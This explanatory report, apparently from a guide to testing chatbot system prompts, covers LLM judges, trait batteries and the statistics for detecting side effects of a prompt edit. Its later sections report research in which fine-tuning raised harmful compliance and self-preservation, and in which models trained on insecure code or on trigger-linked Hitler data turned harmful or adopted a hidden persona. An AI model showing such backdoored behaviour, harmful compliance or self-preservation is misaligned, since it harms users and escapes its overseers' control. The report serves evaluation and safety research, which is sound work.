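The judge, GPT-5.6-luna, scores each reply in two steps. The first step is an evidence gate, in which the judge rates from 0 to 100 how much evidence the reply gives about the trait, and the researchers discard replies that score below 50. The judge then scores the remaining replies on the trait itself. The gate excludes replies such as a formatted list of opening hours from the café chatbot. That reply contains no evidence about sycophancy, so scoring it as 0 would make the chatbot look less sycophantic than it is.

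A gate can also shift the average score for a trait when the trait itself hasn't changed. Suppose 100 replies pass the gate under the baseline prompt, and 80 score 0 for hostility while 20 score 30, for an average of 6. If the bluntness line makes 40 of the replies that scored 0 so short that the gate discards them, and changes nothing else, the average of the remaining 60 is 10, although no reply has become more hostile. A tester should therefore report how many replies the gate discarded under each prompt, and repeat the comparison using only questions whose replies passed under both.

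Hunter and colleagues then put the questions through five stages of quality control:

1. **Probe.** They checked that the judges returned no score for question-and-answer pairs that were clearly irrelevant to the trait.
2. **Cross-score.** They scored every reference answer on all the other traits as well as its own.
3. **Filter.** They removed questions with large gaps on more than one unintended trait. The gap is presumably the difference between the high and low reference answers.
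4. **Revise.** A language model rewrote the removed questions, and they kept the version with the least effect on other traits.
5. **Replenish.** They generated new questions, using the surviving ones as examples, until each trait had enough.

Without these checks, a question that measures two traits can produce a false off-target shift. Suppose that in a hostility question, a customer asks the café chatbot for a refund on an opened bag of coffee. The low-hostility reference answer is a long apology, and the high-hostility one is "No. Learn to read a label." These differ in directness as well as hostility. A chatbot that replied "Sorry, we can't refund opened coffee" would be direct and civil, but its reply might look more like the hostile answer than the polite one. The tester could fix this by making both reference answers equally direct, so that both refuse plainly and only the hostile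 one adds an insult.

With the question fixed this way, the test can still detect a real link between the traits. The model is free to insult the customer, and if it does so more often when given the bluntness instruction, the score will rise.

The filter is fairly lenient, because a question that overlaps with only one unintended trait can stay. If that trait is directness, the one overlap is enough to mislead a developer testing an instruction to be blunt. A stricter rule for a single prompt edit would be to remove or rewrite every question whose reference answers differ much on the target trait. Some overlap will still remain. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that traits such as power-seeking and self-preservation are intrinsically related, so a shift in one after a prompt about the other is less surprising than it looks.

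### Checking the judge

To check their judge, Hunter and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, score 1,200 replies, 50 per trait. They compared the two sets of scores with Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two judges rank the same replies and equals 1 when the rankings are identical. The correlation was 0.92 across all replies and ranged from 0.69 to 0.95 for individual traits. The judges also made the same decision at the evidence gate for 98% of replies.

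The 0.92 correlation between judges partly reflects differences in average scores between traits. Two judges would correlate to some extent even if they agreed only that, say, cooperation scores tend to be high and spitefulness scores low. The figures for individual traits are more relevant for judging whether a particular trait moved.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a judge's reliability score depends partly on which answers are in the sample. If nearly every reply scores between 0 and 5 on spitefulness, two competent judges may rank them differently over trivial details. The 0.69 could therefore come from poor judging or from very similar replies. The paper recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects an answer, measured against human labels.

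Two language models can also agree because they make the same mistake. Hunter and colleagues gave both judges the same prompts, so a badly worded rubric could cause the same errors in both. The researchers only spot-checked agreement with people, so nobody knows how often the judge is wrong on any of the 24 traits.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how expectations affect people's ratings of chatbots, has a better procedure to copy. Three people scored a sample of work using the judge's rubrics, without knowing which model had helped to produce it, what participants had been told about the model, or how the judge had scored it. The researchers then compared how closely the judge agreed with the three people to how closely the people agreed with one another. If people barely agree on what counts as hostile, the rubric needs work before anyone attributes the disagreement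 to a flaw in the judge.

The same researchers checked whether the judge was equally generous to two families of models. It differed from the human scores by 0.33 points for GPT and 0.15 points for Claude, a discrepancy that chance could explain (p = 0.07). A prompt test needs the equivalent check for the two prompts. If $b_0$ is the judge's average error on baseline replies and $b_1$ its average error on replies under the edited prompt, then on average

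$$\text{measured shift} = \text{true shift} + (b_1 - b_0)$$

If a judge scores every reply 10 points too high, the errors cancel when one prompt's scores are subtracted from the other's. But if it scores baseline replies accurately and blunt replies 5 points too high, it creates a false shift of 5 points. The people checking the judge should therefore score replies from both prompts, in random order and without knowing which prompt produced each one.

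This is also a reason not to change judges between the two sets of replies. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade student essays. Their scores correlated with human scores at 0.47 to 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Moving to a newer version of a judge shifted scores by up to 133 points. One judge became unavailable partway through the study.

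Sunkavalli recommends keeping the judge on one version and regularly rescoring the same set of answers to check for changes in the scores. Rescoring a set of 20 essays revealed four of the five version changes. If a provider retires a judge, the tester should rescore the old baseline replies with its replacement instead of comparing the new judge's scores with the old judge's. Averaging several scores from the same judge makes the results more stable, but Sunkavalli found that in most of the tests it did not make them as accurate as a second trained human grader's.

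### When a judge mistakes style for a trait

An instruction to be blunt almost always changes the length and tone of replies. If the judge scores short replies as hostile, hostility will appear to rise even when the chatbot's attitude to the user hasn't changed. Hunter and colleagues list a similar possible explanation for off-target shifts, where training teaches a model a style, such as warmth or hedging, that happens to change its score on another trait.

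It is unclear how much an answer's length affects judges. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite an audit of 21 judges that found almost no bias towards longer answers. But they also found that a simple predictor that used only the surface form of answers could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets. Agreement with such labels is therefore weak evidence that a judge assesses anything beyond style.

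Chen and colleagues argue that a good judge's verdict should change only when an edit alters the quality being judged, and should change whenever one does. They tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. With the judges set to be stable, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. Such a judge would rarely report a shift that hadn't happened but would often miss a small one. Both numbers are necessary because a judge that gave every reply the same score would be perfectly stable. These results concern small edits to scientific claims, so they do not show how well judges detect hostility.

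*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), which examines judges of research ideas, adds a third test in which style and substance conflict. A tester could adapt all three to hostility:

- Shorten baseline replies without making them ruder. The scores should stay about the same.
- Add a sneer to a reply and cut something neutral to keep the length equal. The score should rise.
- Compare a curt but kind reply with a long, elaborately contemptuous one. The contemptuous reply should score higher.

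People should decide whether each edit changes the trait. Chen and colleagues used human annotators for this because a model that both labelled and judged the edits would be checking its own work. The right answer depends on the trait. For example, making a sentence more formal may change its warmth but not its accuracy. The tester also has to decide whether dropping "What a lovely idea!" counts as hostility.

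In the earlier café example, the bluntness line raised the hostility score from 3 to 9. Suppose just shortening the baseline replies raises their score from 3 to 7. Length could then account for most of the six-point shift. The tester could add "Do not treat brevity as hostility" to the rubric, rescore the replies from both prompts, and repeat the three tests to check that the judge still detects insults.

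One trait can also influence a judge's scores for the others, which psychologists call a halo effect. If the judge scores hostility, honesty and competence together, a rude reply may lose points for honesty too. Sunkavalli found that asking for each score separately halved the effect in essay grading, so a trait battery should use a separate request for each trait.

### Scores near the ends of the scale

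If a trait scores close to 0 or 100 under the baseline prompt, the test can detect movement in only one direction. The café chatbot's hostility averages 3, so a line that made it kinder could lower that average by at most 3 points. Hunter and colleagues treat a trait as being at the floor or ceiling when more than half of its baseline scores are at most 5 or at least 95. In one analysis, they ignored near-zero shifts in such traits because they could not tell whether the trait had stayed the same or the score had no room to move. The same caution applies to any prompt test that finds no shift.

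Many desirable traits already score near the top of the scale. In the two models Zeng and colleagues tested, all nine agent traits scored at least 70 without any intervention, and pushing the models further towards those traits, using directions in their internal activations, raised the scores by at most 10 points. A prompt line would probably not make such an agent look much more ethical or collaborative, but it could still make the agent less so, so it makes sense for the tester to concentrate on decreases.

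Harder questions can make a trait more likely to appear. A question about opening hours will almost never provoke a hostile reply, but a user who insults the chatbot might. The tester should choose these questions using a trial run of the baseline prompt, then collect fresh baseline replies for the comparison. Some questions will score unusually high or low in the trial by chance, and their scores will tend to move back towards the average when they are run again. If the tester reused the trial scores as the baseline, that movement would look like an effect of the instruction.

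Another approach is to stretch the ends of the scale. Hunter and colleagues convert each score $s$ before averaging:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}, \quad \text{where } q = \frac{s+0.5}{101}$$

On this scale, a change from 2 to 4 is about 0.61, while a change from 50 to 52 is only 0.08. This suits a trait such as harmful compliance, where going from 2 to 4 means much more than going from 50 to 52. But it also magnifies inconsistency in the judge's scores. If the judge scores a harmless reply 0 once and 3 another time, the difference is about 2.0, as large as a change from 50 to 88. And no rescaling can show a decrease in a reply that already scores 0. A tester who uses the stretched scale should report the original scores as well.

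For serious harms, it also helps to read individual replies. An increase in average harmful compliance from 2 to 4 could mean that many replies became slightly less cautious, or that two replies in every hundred went from complete refusal to full cooperation. The developer should count the replies that crossed a threshold such as 50 and read each of them.

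## What experiments have found about unintended trait changes

Hunter and colleagues ran the broadest experiment so far on off-target shifts, using a battery they built for it. They pushed language models towards each of 24 traits in turn and measured how the other 23 changed. Their results show roughly how large such shifts tend to be, which traits change together, and how hard the shifts are to predict. Smaller experiments by other researchers show how much an instruction's effect depends on the model's earlier training.

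### Putting different traits on one scale

A six-point rise in hostility and a six-point rise in honesty may not be equally large changes, because some traits vary more than others from question to question. Hunter and colleagues therefore average the stretched scores described in the previous section and divide any change by how much the trait's scores vary. If $M$ is the unmodified model and $M_A$ is the same model after the researchers have pushed it towards trait $A$, the shift in trait $B$ is

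$$S(A \to B) = \frac{L_B(M_A) - L_B(M)}{\sigma_B}$$

where $L_B$ is a model's average stretched score over the test questions for trait $B$, and $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of those stretched scores.

Suppose the standard deviation is 1.5 and every reply in a test gets the same score. A rise from 10 to 20 then counts as 0.52, while a rise from 50 to 60 counts as 0.27. In the café example, the bluntness line raised directness from 40 to 70 (0.83) and hostility from 3 to 9 (0.71), and lowered sycophancy from 35 to 22 (−0.42). On this scale, the six-point change in hostility is larger than the 13-point change in sycophancy.

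The researchers calculated the standard deviation across the unmodified model and every version of it that they produced by the same method. It therefore differs between models and methods, so a shift of 0.5 standard deviations after a system prompt may be a different number of points from the same shift after training.

### The experiment

Hunter and colleagues used four methods to raise each trait:

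- a system prompt that asked for the trait;
- eight example answers showing the trait, placed before the question;
- fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model itself, on 50 example answers;
- reinforcement learning, in which the model practised answering questions and the judge's score for the trait served as the reward.

The researchers tested three models: Qwen3.5-9B, a small chat model; Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the same model before its developer trained it to be an assistant; and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, a larger model from a different family. They used all four methods only on Qwen3.5-9B. They did not try the eight examples on Nemotron, and the base model takes no system prompt, so the system-prompt results come only from Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron.

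That makes ten combinations of model and method and, with 24 traits, 240 runs, each done once. The researchers excluded 24 runs in which the target trait moved by less than 0.2 in the intended direction, because a failed attempt to raise a trait provides little evidence about the side effects of raising it. They also fine-tuned each model towards the low end of seven traits, which added 21 runs.

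System prompts were the most reliable method. The only trait they failed to raise was compliance with harmful requests, and this happened in both models. Fine-tuning raised that trait in all three models. This is mildly reassuring for a developer who worries that a prompt edit will weaken refusals. But a model may resist a prompt that openly asks it to help people do harm more easily than it resists a line about tone that weakens refusals as a side effect.

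The prompts also limit what a developer can learn from the experiment about a normal edit, because each one asked for its trait directly. Telling a model to be narcissistic is a good way to find out what else changes when narcissism rises, but a café chatbot's prompt would not include that instruction. Instructions in ordinary products mostly ask for behaviour, such as shorter answers or plainer criticism, and any effect on character is incidental.

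### How large the off-target shifts were

For each run, Hunter and colleagues averaged the sizes of the off-target shifts, ignoring their direction, and divided that average by the shift in the target trait. The median ratio was 0.27, so the other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the target. The ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 when calculated separately for each method, model family and model size. Larger shifts in the target tended to come with larger off-target shifts (correlation 0.45).

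In the café example, a ratio of 0.27 would give an average off-target shift of about 0.22. With a standard deviation of 1.5, that is about eight points for a trait that starts at 50 and just over one point for a trait that starts at 3. The hostility shift of 0.71 would be roughly three times that average, which is a good reason to examine it first.

One trait can still shift a lot when the average shift is small. When the researchers fine-tuned models to state their positions more confidently, agreeableness fell by 2.2 on average. Of the traits tested, confidence is probably the closest to bluntness, and agreeableness is one of the closest to the opposite of hostility, so this result should interest the café developer even though it comes from fine-tuning.

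Chance also adds to the 0.27, because the figure ignores the direction of the shifts, so random errors don't cancel. The unit is roughly the spread of scores between questions, so with 100 questions per trait, two identical prompts could differ by about 0.1 on a typical trait through sampling alone. The researchers report no test of a neutral system prompt as a control, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from having any instruction at all.

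### Which traits moved together

The same system prompts had similar side effects in both chat models. Hunter and colleagues ranked the off-target shifts in each model, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.83. If the shifts followed a bell curve centred on zero, the two models would have moved in the same direction for about 82% of trait pairs. The correlations were lower for the other methods, at 0.71 for fine-tuning, 0.63 for reinforcement learning and 0.54 for example answers.

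The 0.83 correlation between the two models is the study's most encouraging result for a developer moving a prompt to a new model, since the old results should show which traits to check first. It may overstate the models' similarity a little. Both models received identical prompts, so a side effect caused by one odd phrase would appear in both and raise the correlation. Some traits may also rise under almost any instruction, which would make the models look alike without showing that they respond alike to a particular trait. The study also tested only two models, and neither is one of the large commercial models that most chatbots run on.

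To see which traits rise and fall together, the researchers ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a small number of underlying dimensions in many measurements. They used the 19 traits that have the clearest counterparts in human psychology and found three clusters, which together account for about half of the variation:

- Narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy rise together, along with claims of sentience and the acquisition of resources, which fit less closely.
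- Agreeableness rises with care for the user and for animals, while punitiveness, spitefulness and neuroticism fall.
- Honesty and humility, which the battery treats as one trait, rise with cooperation and rule-based ethics.

The clusters were very similar in all three models. Self-preservation and utilitarian ethics did not fit well into any cluster. The number of clusters, three, is less certain, since a standard test suggested four for Nemotron, and fine-tuning runs alone supported only one or two. The analysis also pooled all four methods of pushing a model towards a trait, so system prompts alone might produce different clusters.

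In this experiment, sycophancy was associated mainly with narcissism and power-seeking, not with agreeableness as many people would expect. A line added to make a chatbot kinder therefore won't necessarily make it flatter users more. Developers have a reason to test for sycophancy when they add a line to make a chatbot sound more ambitious or self-assured.

### How well anyone can predict a shift

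If developers could predict side effects, they could check a short list of likely ones and skip much of the testing. Hunter and colleagues compared several ways of predicting how fine-tuning a model towards one trait changes its other traits. The table gives the correlation between each prediction and the shifts they measured.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with fine-tuning shifts |
|---|---|
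| Fine-tuning other models towards the same trait | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning the same model towards other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning towards the same trait | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning the same model on neutral answers | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
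| The model's own forecast | about 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, of the second trait on the first | 0.18 |

Testing a system prompt is a quick way to predict the effects of fine-tuning, but a correlation of 0.58 is modest. On the same bell-curve assumption, the prompt would correctly predict the direction of the shift for about 70% of trait pairs. Fine-tuning results presumably also help predict the effects of a prompt, so a developer can use published ones to decide what to test, but not to estimate the shift.

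The third row of the table predicts that each run will change by the average of the other runs' changes, which the researchers call drift. This prediction ignores the target trait but performs as well as the one in the second row, which makes the second row's result less impressive. In Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning towards the other traits raised claims of sentience by 0.72 on average, raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 and lowered care for the user by 0.99. These changes were in the direction of the base model, with a correlation of 0.88, which suggests that fine-tuning on almost anything partly undoes the training that turned the base model into an assistant.

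A system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't undo training the way fine-tuning can. It might still have a side effect common to different instructions, which a tester can look for by using sham instructions as controls.

#### Human personality as a guide

If the persona account is right, traits that tend to occur together in people, such as narcissism and power-seeking, should also shift together in models. To test this, Hunter and colleagues matched each trait in the battery to its nearest human counterpart. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 use published findings about people to predict a shift for every pair of traits.

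The predictions correlated with the fine-tuning shifts at 0.32, and at 0.41 for the pairs with the strongest correlations in people. Because the three models' results correlated with one another at only about 0.69, the researchers say human psychology accounts for roughly half of what is predictable. The 0.32 also depends on Claude's translation, which involved choosing by hand how strongly each trait reflects six broad factors, so a different translation might give a higher or lower correlation.

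The prediction errors are more useful to a tester than the average. A correlation between two traits in people is the same in both directions, but the side effects in models often depended on which trait was trained. Fine-tuning towards honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, almost exactly as predicted. Fine-tuning towards narcissism was predicted to lower honesty and humility by the same amount, but lowered them by only 0.08. Training for spitefulness raised compliance with harmful requests by 1.2 and power-seeking by 0.43, while training for power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12. So a developer who finds that a hostile prompt makes a chatbot more direct can't assume that a prompt for directness will make it more hostile.

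Traits without a clear human counterpart were especially hard to predict. The correlation between human-based predictions and observed shifts was −0.14 for self-preservation, compared with 0.49 to 0.71 for narcissism, power-seeking and compliance with harmful requests.

*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) also found a partial match, using a different method. It changed the Big Five traits by intervening in models' internal activations, then tested whether the traits moved together as one theory of human personality predicts. The theory groups conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability (low neuroticism) together, and extraversion with openness. The traits moved in the predicted direction in 46% of cases, and no model fitted the whole theory. Agreeableness and conscientiousness moved together as predicted in ten models, but neuroticism and conscientiousness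 behaved as predicted in only one.

Human psychology is therefore a poor reason for leaving a trait out of a test.

#### Asking a model to forecast

Claude Opus 5.5 also predicted the size of every shift without the human data. It could read the trait definitions, test questions, system prompts and scoring rules, but none of the results. Hunter and colleagues had it work under nine assumptions, such as that training teaches a style that happens to affect other scores, or that training shifts the assistant's persona. A further condition, run in two versions, let Claude choose its own method. The correlations between predicted and measured shifts ranged from about 0.21 to 0.35. Claude's own choice of method did about as well as the best theory, and repeated runs with the same instructions varied from 0.29 to 0.35, so the differences between theories are mostly too small to interpret.

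The three models' forecasts about themselves were worse, with a correlation of about 0.24. Each model predicted whether fine-tuning it towards one trait would raise, lower or not change another. The models got the direction right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude under its best assumption. The gap is small given that Claude is far more capable, but neither forecast is good enough to replace a measurement. Still, a language model's forecast takes almost no effort to get, so asking for one before a test is a sensible way to find more traits to check.

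### The harmful cases came from fine-tuning

Developers will probably worry most about cases where training a harmless-sounding trait strengthened a dangerous one. Hunter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to be cooperative raised their compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, and fine-tuning them to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10. Both figures are averages across three models, all of which showed an increase. Training for a love of risk also raised harmful compliance, by 0.65, and training for virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56.

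None of these figures comes from a test of a system prompt. The published chart of system-prompt shifts for Qwen3.5-9B uses colours instead of numbers. A developer planning to write "You are a cooperative assistant" could look for the corresponding shift in the data the researchers have released. Without that figure, the developer can't conclude that adding the line raises harmful compliance by 0.84, or that it raises harmful compliance at all.

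The rise in harmful compliance after cooperation training is also probably partly drift. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B towards other traits raised harmful compliance by 0.56 on average, so much of the rise in that model may come from fine-tuning of any kind. Drift may also explain why cooperation training lowered care for the user by 0.52 averaged over the three models, since Qwen's average drift on that trait was almost twice as large. I would still take the rise in harmful compliance seriously, because it appeared in every model and cooperation could plausibly include going along with a bad request.

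The units can also be misleading. With a standard deviation of 1.5, a shift of 0.84 could raise a model's harmful compliance from 2 to 8 or from 50 to 78. A developer would respond very differently to those two changes.

### The same line in differently trained models

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the effect of a system-prompt line depends on the model. The researchers fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which can make a model broadly harmful. During training, the system prompt read "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Training with such a prompt is known to limit the damage, possibly because it gives the model an explanation for the bad code that applies only when the prompt is present. The researchers then tested the copies on eight open-ended questions under new system prompts that did not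 ask for anything harmful.

Two of the new prompts, one describing the model as "a direct, honest assistant" and the other as a "maximally truth-seeking AI", could easily appear in a commercial product. Both led the fine-tuned copies to give harmful answers. A prompt that nearly matched two of the three lines xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts had an even stronger effect. Those two lines were about telling it like it is and mirroring a post's tone.

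These prompts did not produce harmful answers in ordinary GPT-4.1 or in copies fine-tuned on secure code. This makes it more plausible that Grok's new prompt lines and its training were jointly responsible, but does not prove it. Nobody outside xAI knows whether Grok's training included anything comparable. The eight questions also included no hostile post for the model to mirror, so ordinary GPT-4.1 might have done worse in a thread on X.

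Tests of an earlier model in the same line of work show that a single line can have unpredictable effects. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched facts about Hitler's life without naming him (his favourite composer was Wagner, for example), mixed with 3,000 ordinary answers. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format, which became a trigger. When Dubiński and colleagues used that format to ask the model its name, with no system prompt, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time.

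| System prompt | Replies naming Hitler |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% |
| "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" | 0% |

Asking for an unexpected character removed the behaviour completely, while asking for humour more than doubled it. A person reading these instructions would probably expect the opposite, since the first sounds like an invitation to play somebody shocking. The same models gave harmful answers to the eight general questions 3% to 19% of the time, depending on the system prompt, compared with 11% without one. The researchers saw no clear pattern in which prompts helped.

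This was a deliberately damaged model, and the tests included the unusual format that served as its trigger. Without that format, the fine-tuned models behaved normally, so a harmless role-play line should not make a standard chatbot claim to be Hitler. But if training has left a hidden tendency in a model, a tester may not be able to tell from reading a line carefully whether the line will strengthen or suppress that tendency.

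Copies of a model trained on the same data can respond differently to the same instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten further copies on the Hitler data with the "unexpected character" line in the system prompt, and left out one in which the line had failed to suppress the Hitler persona. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the remaining copies never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time, although the copies differed only in the random numbers used during training. Developers therefore have reason to repeat the trait tests when a provider updates a model, even if the prompt and the model's name stay the same.

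Meaningless text can also strongly affect such models. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) added one or a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight questions and had a judge rate how evil the replies were from 0 to 100. The rating for the same question varied by 52 to 74 points on average, depending on the fine-tuned model. The tokens were in the user's message, not the system prompt, but the result is another reason to use several sham lines instead of one.

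### Where a shift shows up

A trait can rise by the same average amount in two models but appear in different kinds of conversation. Li and colleagues studied this by comparing models fine-tuned on insecure code with models whose system prompt told them to be evil. They took 2,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and measured how similar the original model's internal activations on each question were to those produced by the insecure-code training examples.

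The fine-tuned models gave less evil replies to questions that were further from the training examples. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.75 over four models. With the evil system prompt, it averaged only −0.08, although the replies were more evil overall (50 on the 0–100 scale, compared with 28 after fine-tuning). With eight examples of evil answers instead of a system prompt, the correlation was +0.43.

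The researchers conclude that this kind of fine-tuning does not simply give a model a general evil persona. That seems fair, but the near-zero figure for the system prompt is weaker evidence than it looks. The prompted models had never seen the insecure code, so there was little reason to expect distance from it to predict their behaviour. The average also obscures strong, opposite correlations of −0.66 for Olmo-3.1-32B and +0.69 for Gemma-3-27B, so the same prompt concentrated evil replies at opposite ends of the range of questions.

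For a tester, the difference between Olmo and Gemma matters more than the average. Questions that reliably expose a shift in one model may miss it in another, even with the same prompt. The questions therefore need to cover the range of things users ask, including topics with no obvious connection to the new instruction. The experiment involved a single trait and a prompt that asked for it by name, so a milder instruction could produce a different pattern.

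### Ordinary product lines

No published study appears to add or remove ordinary lines of a product's system prompt one at a time and measure the effect on a broad set of traits. Companies may have run such tests privately, as xAI says it did after the Grok incident. Published studies either use realistic instructions but measure few traits, or measure many traits but change the model in some other way.

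Instructions to be warm are the closest to an ordinary system-prompt edit. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) compared making models warmer by prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The effects varied with the task, model and method, and were neither uniformly good nor uniformly bad. Much of the damage from fine-tuning on one set of conversations also occurred when the researchers used the original conversations, which had not been rewritten to be warm. As with drift, someone who tested only the warm version would have attributed that damage to warmth.

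*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 open-weight models, ranging from 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, agreeable or disagreeable characters to play and measured their sycophancy. Agreeable characters made some models considerably more sycophantic, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but had much less effect on Granite 3.3 2B and GPT-OSS 20B. In some models, the relationship was absent or reversed. In the larger experiment, by contrast, sycophancy clustered mainly with narcissism. The two results are compatible, because a trait can be linked to several others, but together they make it risky to guess how a friendly or unfriendly instruction will affect sycophancy in a particular model.

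The models' baseline sycophancy ranged from 0.12 to the maximum of 1.00. The ceiling effect described earlier would hide any increase in models that started at or near 1.00.

Giving a model a role can change how it handles tasks as well as its character. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), telling two models that they were librarians changed how one of them handled programming requests, even though the role did not forbid writing code. The other model was unaffected. A developer who gives a general assistant a job title to set its tone should check that it still does its other tasks.

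*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how strengthening each of many behaviours affected the others. The researchers changed the model's activations directly, so they could strengthen each behaviour gradually and fit a line through the resulting scores. A system-prompt instruction has no adjustable strength setting, so a developer can only approximate one by writing versions of different strength, such as "Be direct", "Be blunt" and "Be brutally blunt", and checking whether hostility rises with them.

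The ratio of 0.27 is probably a reasonable first guess for an ordinary system-prompt line, but it could be too high or too low. Most lines in product prompts are milder than a direct request for a trait, and weaker shifts in the target trait tend to come with weaker shifts in other traits, so their side effects should usually be smaller. But an interaction with another line in a real prompt could make a side effect much larger.

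Researchers would have plenty of real lines to test. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) analysed the text of 407 leaked or reconstructed system prompts from 62 vendors and sorted their contents into concerns such as safety, legal requirements and formatting, but it did not measure behaviour. A future study could add each of a few hundred lines from such a collection to the same baseline, do the same with several sham lines, and score the replies on a battery like the one with 24 traits. With 3,683 questions and one reply per question, 200 lines would need about 740,000 replies per model, a large but affordable number for an AI company.

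## Telling a real shift from noise

A chatbot's trait scores vary between runs even when its prompt stays the same, because the model chooses its words partly at random. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, ran 40 model configurations twice on 180 questions about self-interest, and the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. So if hostility rises by 6 points after a developer adds a line asking for bluntness, as in the café example, part or all of the rise could be due to chance.

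Published comparisons often don't report how large a difference chance alone could produce. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. In proposed guidelines, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and NIST, the US standards agency, now ask testers for error estimates such as confidence intervals.

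### Comparing the prompts question by question

The tester asks the same questions under both prompts and, for each question, subtracts the baseline score from the score under the edited prompt. The average of these differences is the measured shift. Its standard error, which indicates how far it is likely to be from the true shift, is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of questions. Suppose a battery has 24 off-target traits with 100 questions each, and that the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points for every trait. (These numbers are invented.) The standard error is then 20/√100 = 2 points.

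Subtracting scores question by question helps because some questions provoke hostility under any prompt, and the subtraction cancels that variation. If the hostility scores had a standard deviation of 25 under each prompt and the tester compared only the two averages, the standard error would be 3.5. The tester would need about three times as many questions to bring it back to 2. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls the reduction from pairing "free" and recommends the paired calculation wherever it is feasible.

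The formula assumes the questions are independent. If the 100 questions are really 20 scenarios with five wordings each, they contain less information than 100 separate scenarios. With a correlation of 0.5 between differences within a scenario, the standard error rises from 2 to about 3.5. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. Kaplan tested six paraphrases of each of 30 questions and counted them as 30 observations, not 180. Hunter and colleagues generated their questions from seed scenarios, so their battery may need similar treatment.

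Several replies to one question are not independent observations, so the tester should average them so that each question contributes one difference. A question drops out when the judge finds no evidence about the trait in one of the two replies. If that happens to 20 of the 100 questions, the standard error rises from about 2.0 to 2.2.

### More replies or more questions

Collecting more replies to each question reduces only part of the noise. Miller splits the variance of a difference into two parts:

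$$s_d^2 = \omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_1^2}{K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of replies per question under each prompt, and $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_1^2$ measure how much replies to the same question vary under the baseline and edited prompts. The remaining term, $\omega^2$, measures how much the line's true effect varies from question to question. For example, a bluntness line may change replies a lot when a user describes a bad business plan and not at all when a user asks for the time. Collecting more replies per question does not reduce this variation.

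Suppose each part accounts for half the variance when $K$ is 1. The table compares two ways of allocating the same number of replies.

| Replies per prompt | Standard error, 100 questions with repeated replies | Standard error, one reply to each of more questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 200 | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| 500 | 1.55 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 1.48 | 0.63 |

Even unlimited replies to the same 100 questions would only bring the standard error down to 1.41, the same as one reply to each of 200 questions. But generating more replies takes little work, while somebody has to write and check new questions.

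The share of noise that comes from variation between replies to the same question differs from test to test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that it is usually the larger share when researchers compare models on tests with correct answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models had to reach about 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and repeated answers. Wang did not study traits, but most of the noise in Kaplan's trait tests also came from the models' randomness. A tester can estimate this share with a trial run of about five replies per question.

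Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove randomness, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions. In one of Miller's examples, a true/false test, it triples the minimum variance.

### How small a shift the test can detect

A tester who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm counts a measured shift as significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 3.9 points here. A true shift of 3.9 points would pass that threshold only half the time, because the measured value is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true shift has to be 5.6 points, or 2.8 standard errors, the same multiple Kaplan uses.

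A true shift of 3 points has only about a 32% chance of being detected. When the test does detect such a shift, it overestimates the size, because only measured shifts above 3.9 points count as significant. This may have happened in Kaplan's preliminary run on seven dimensions, where one of the two clearest results was a fall of about 18 points in how often a model declined to act in its own interest. With new questions, the fall was 12 points. The developer should therefore use a repeat test with fresh questions to estimate the size of a surprising shift.

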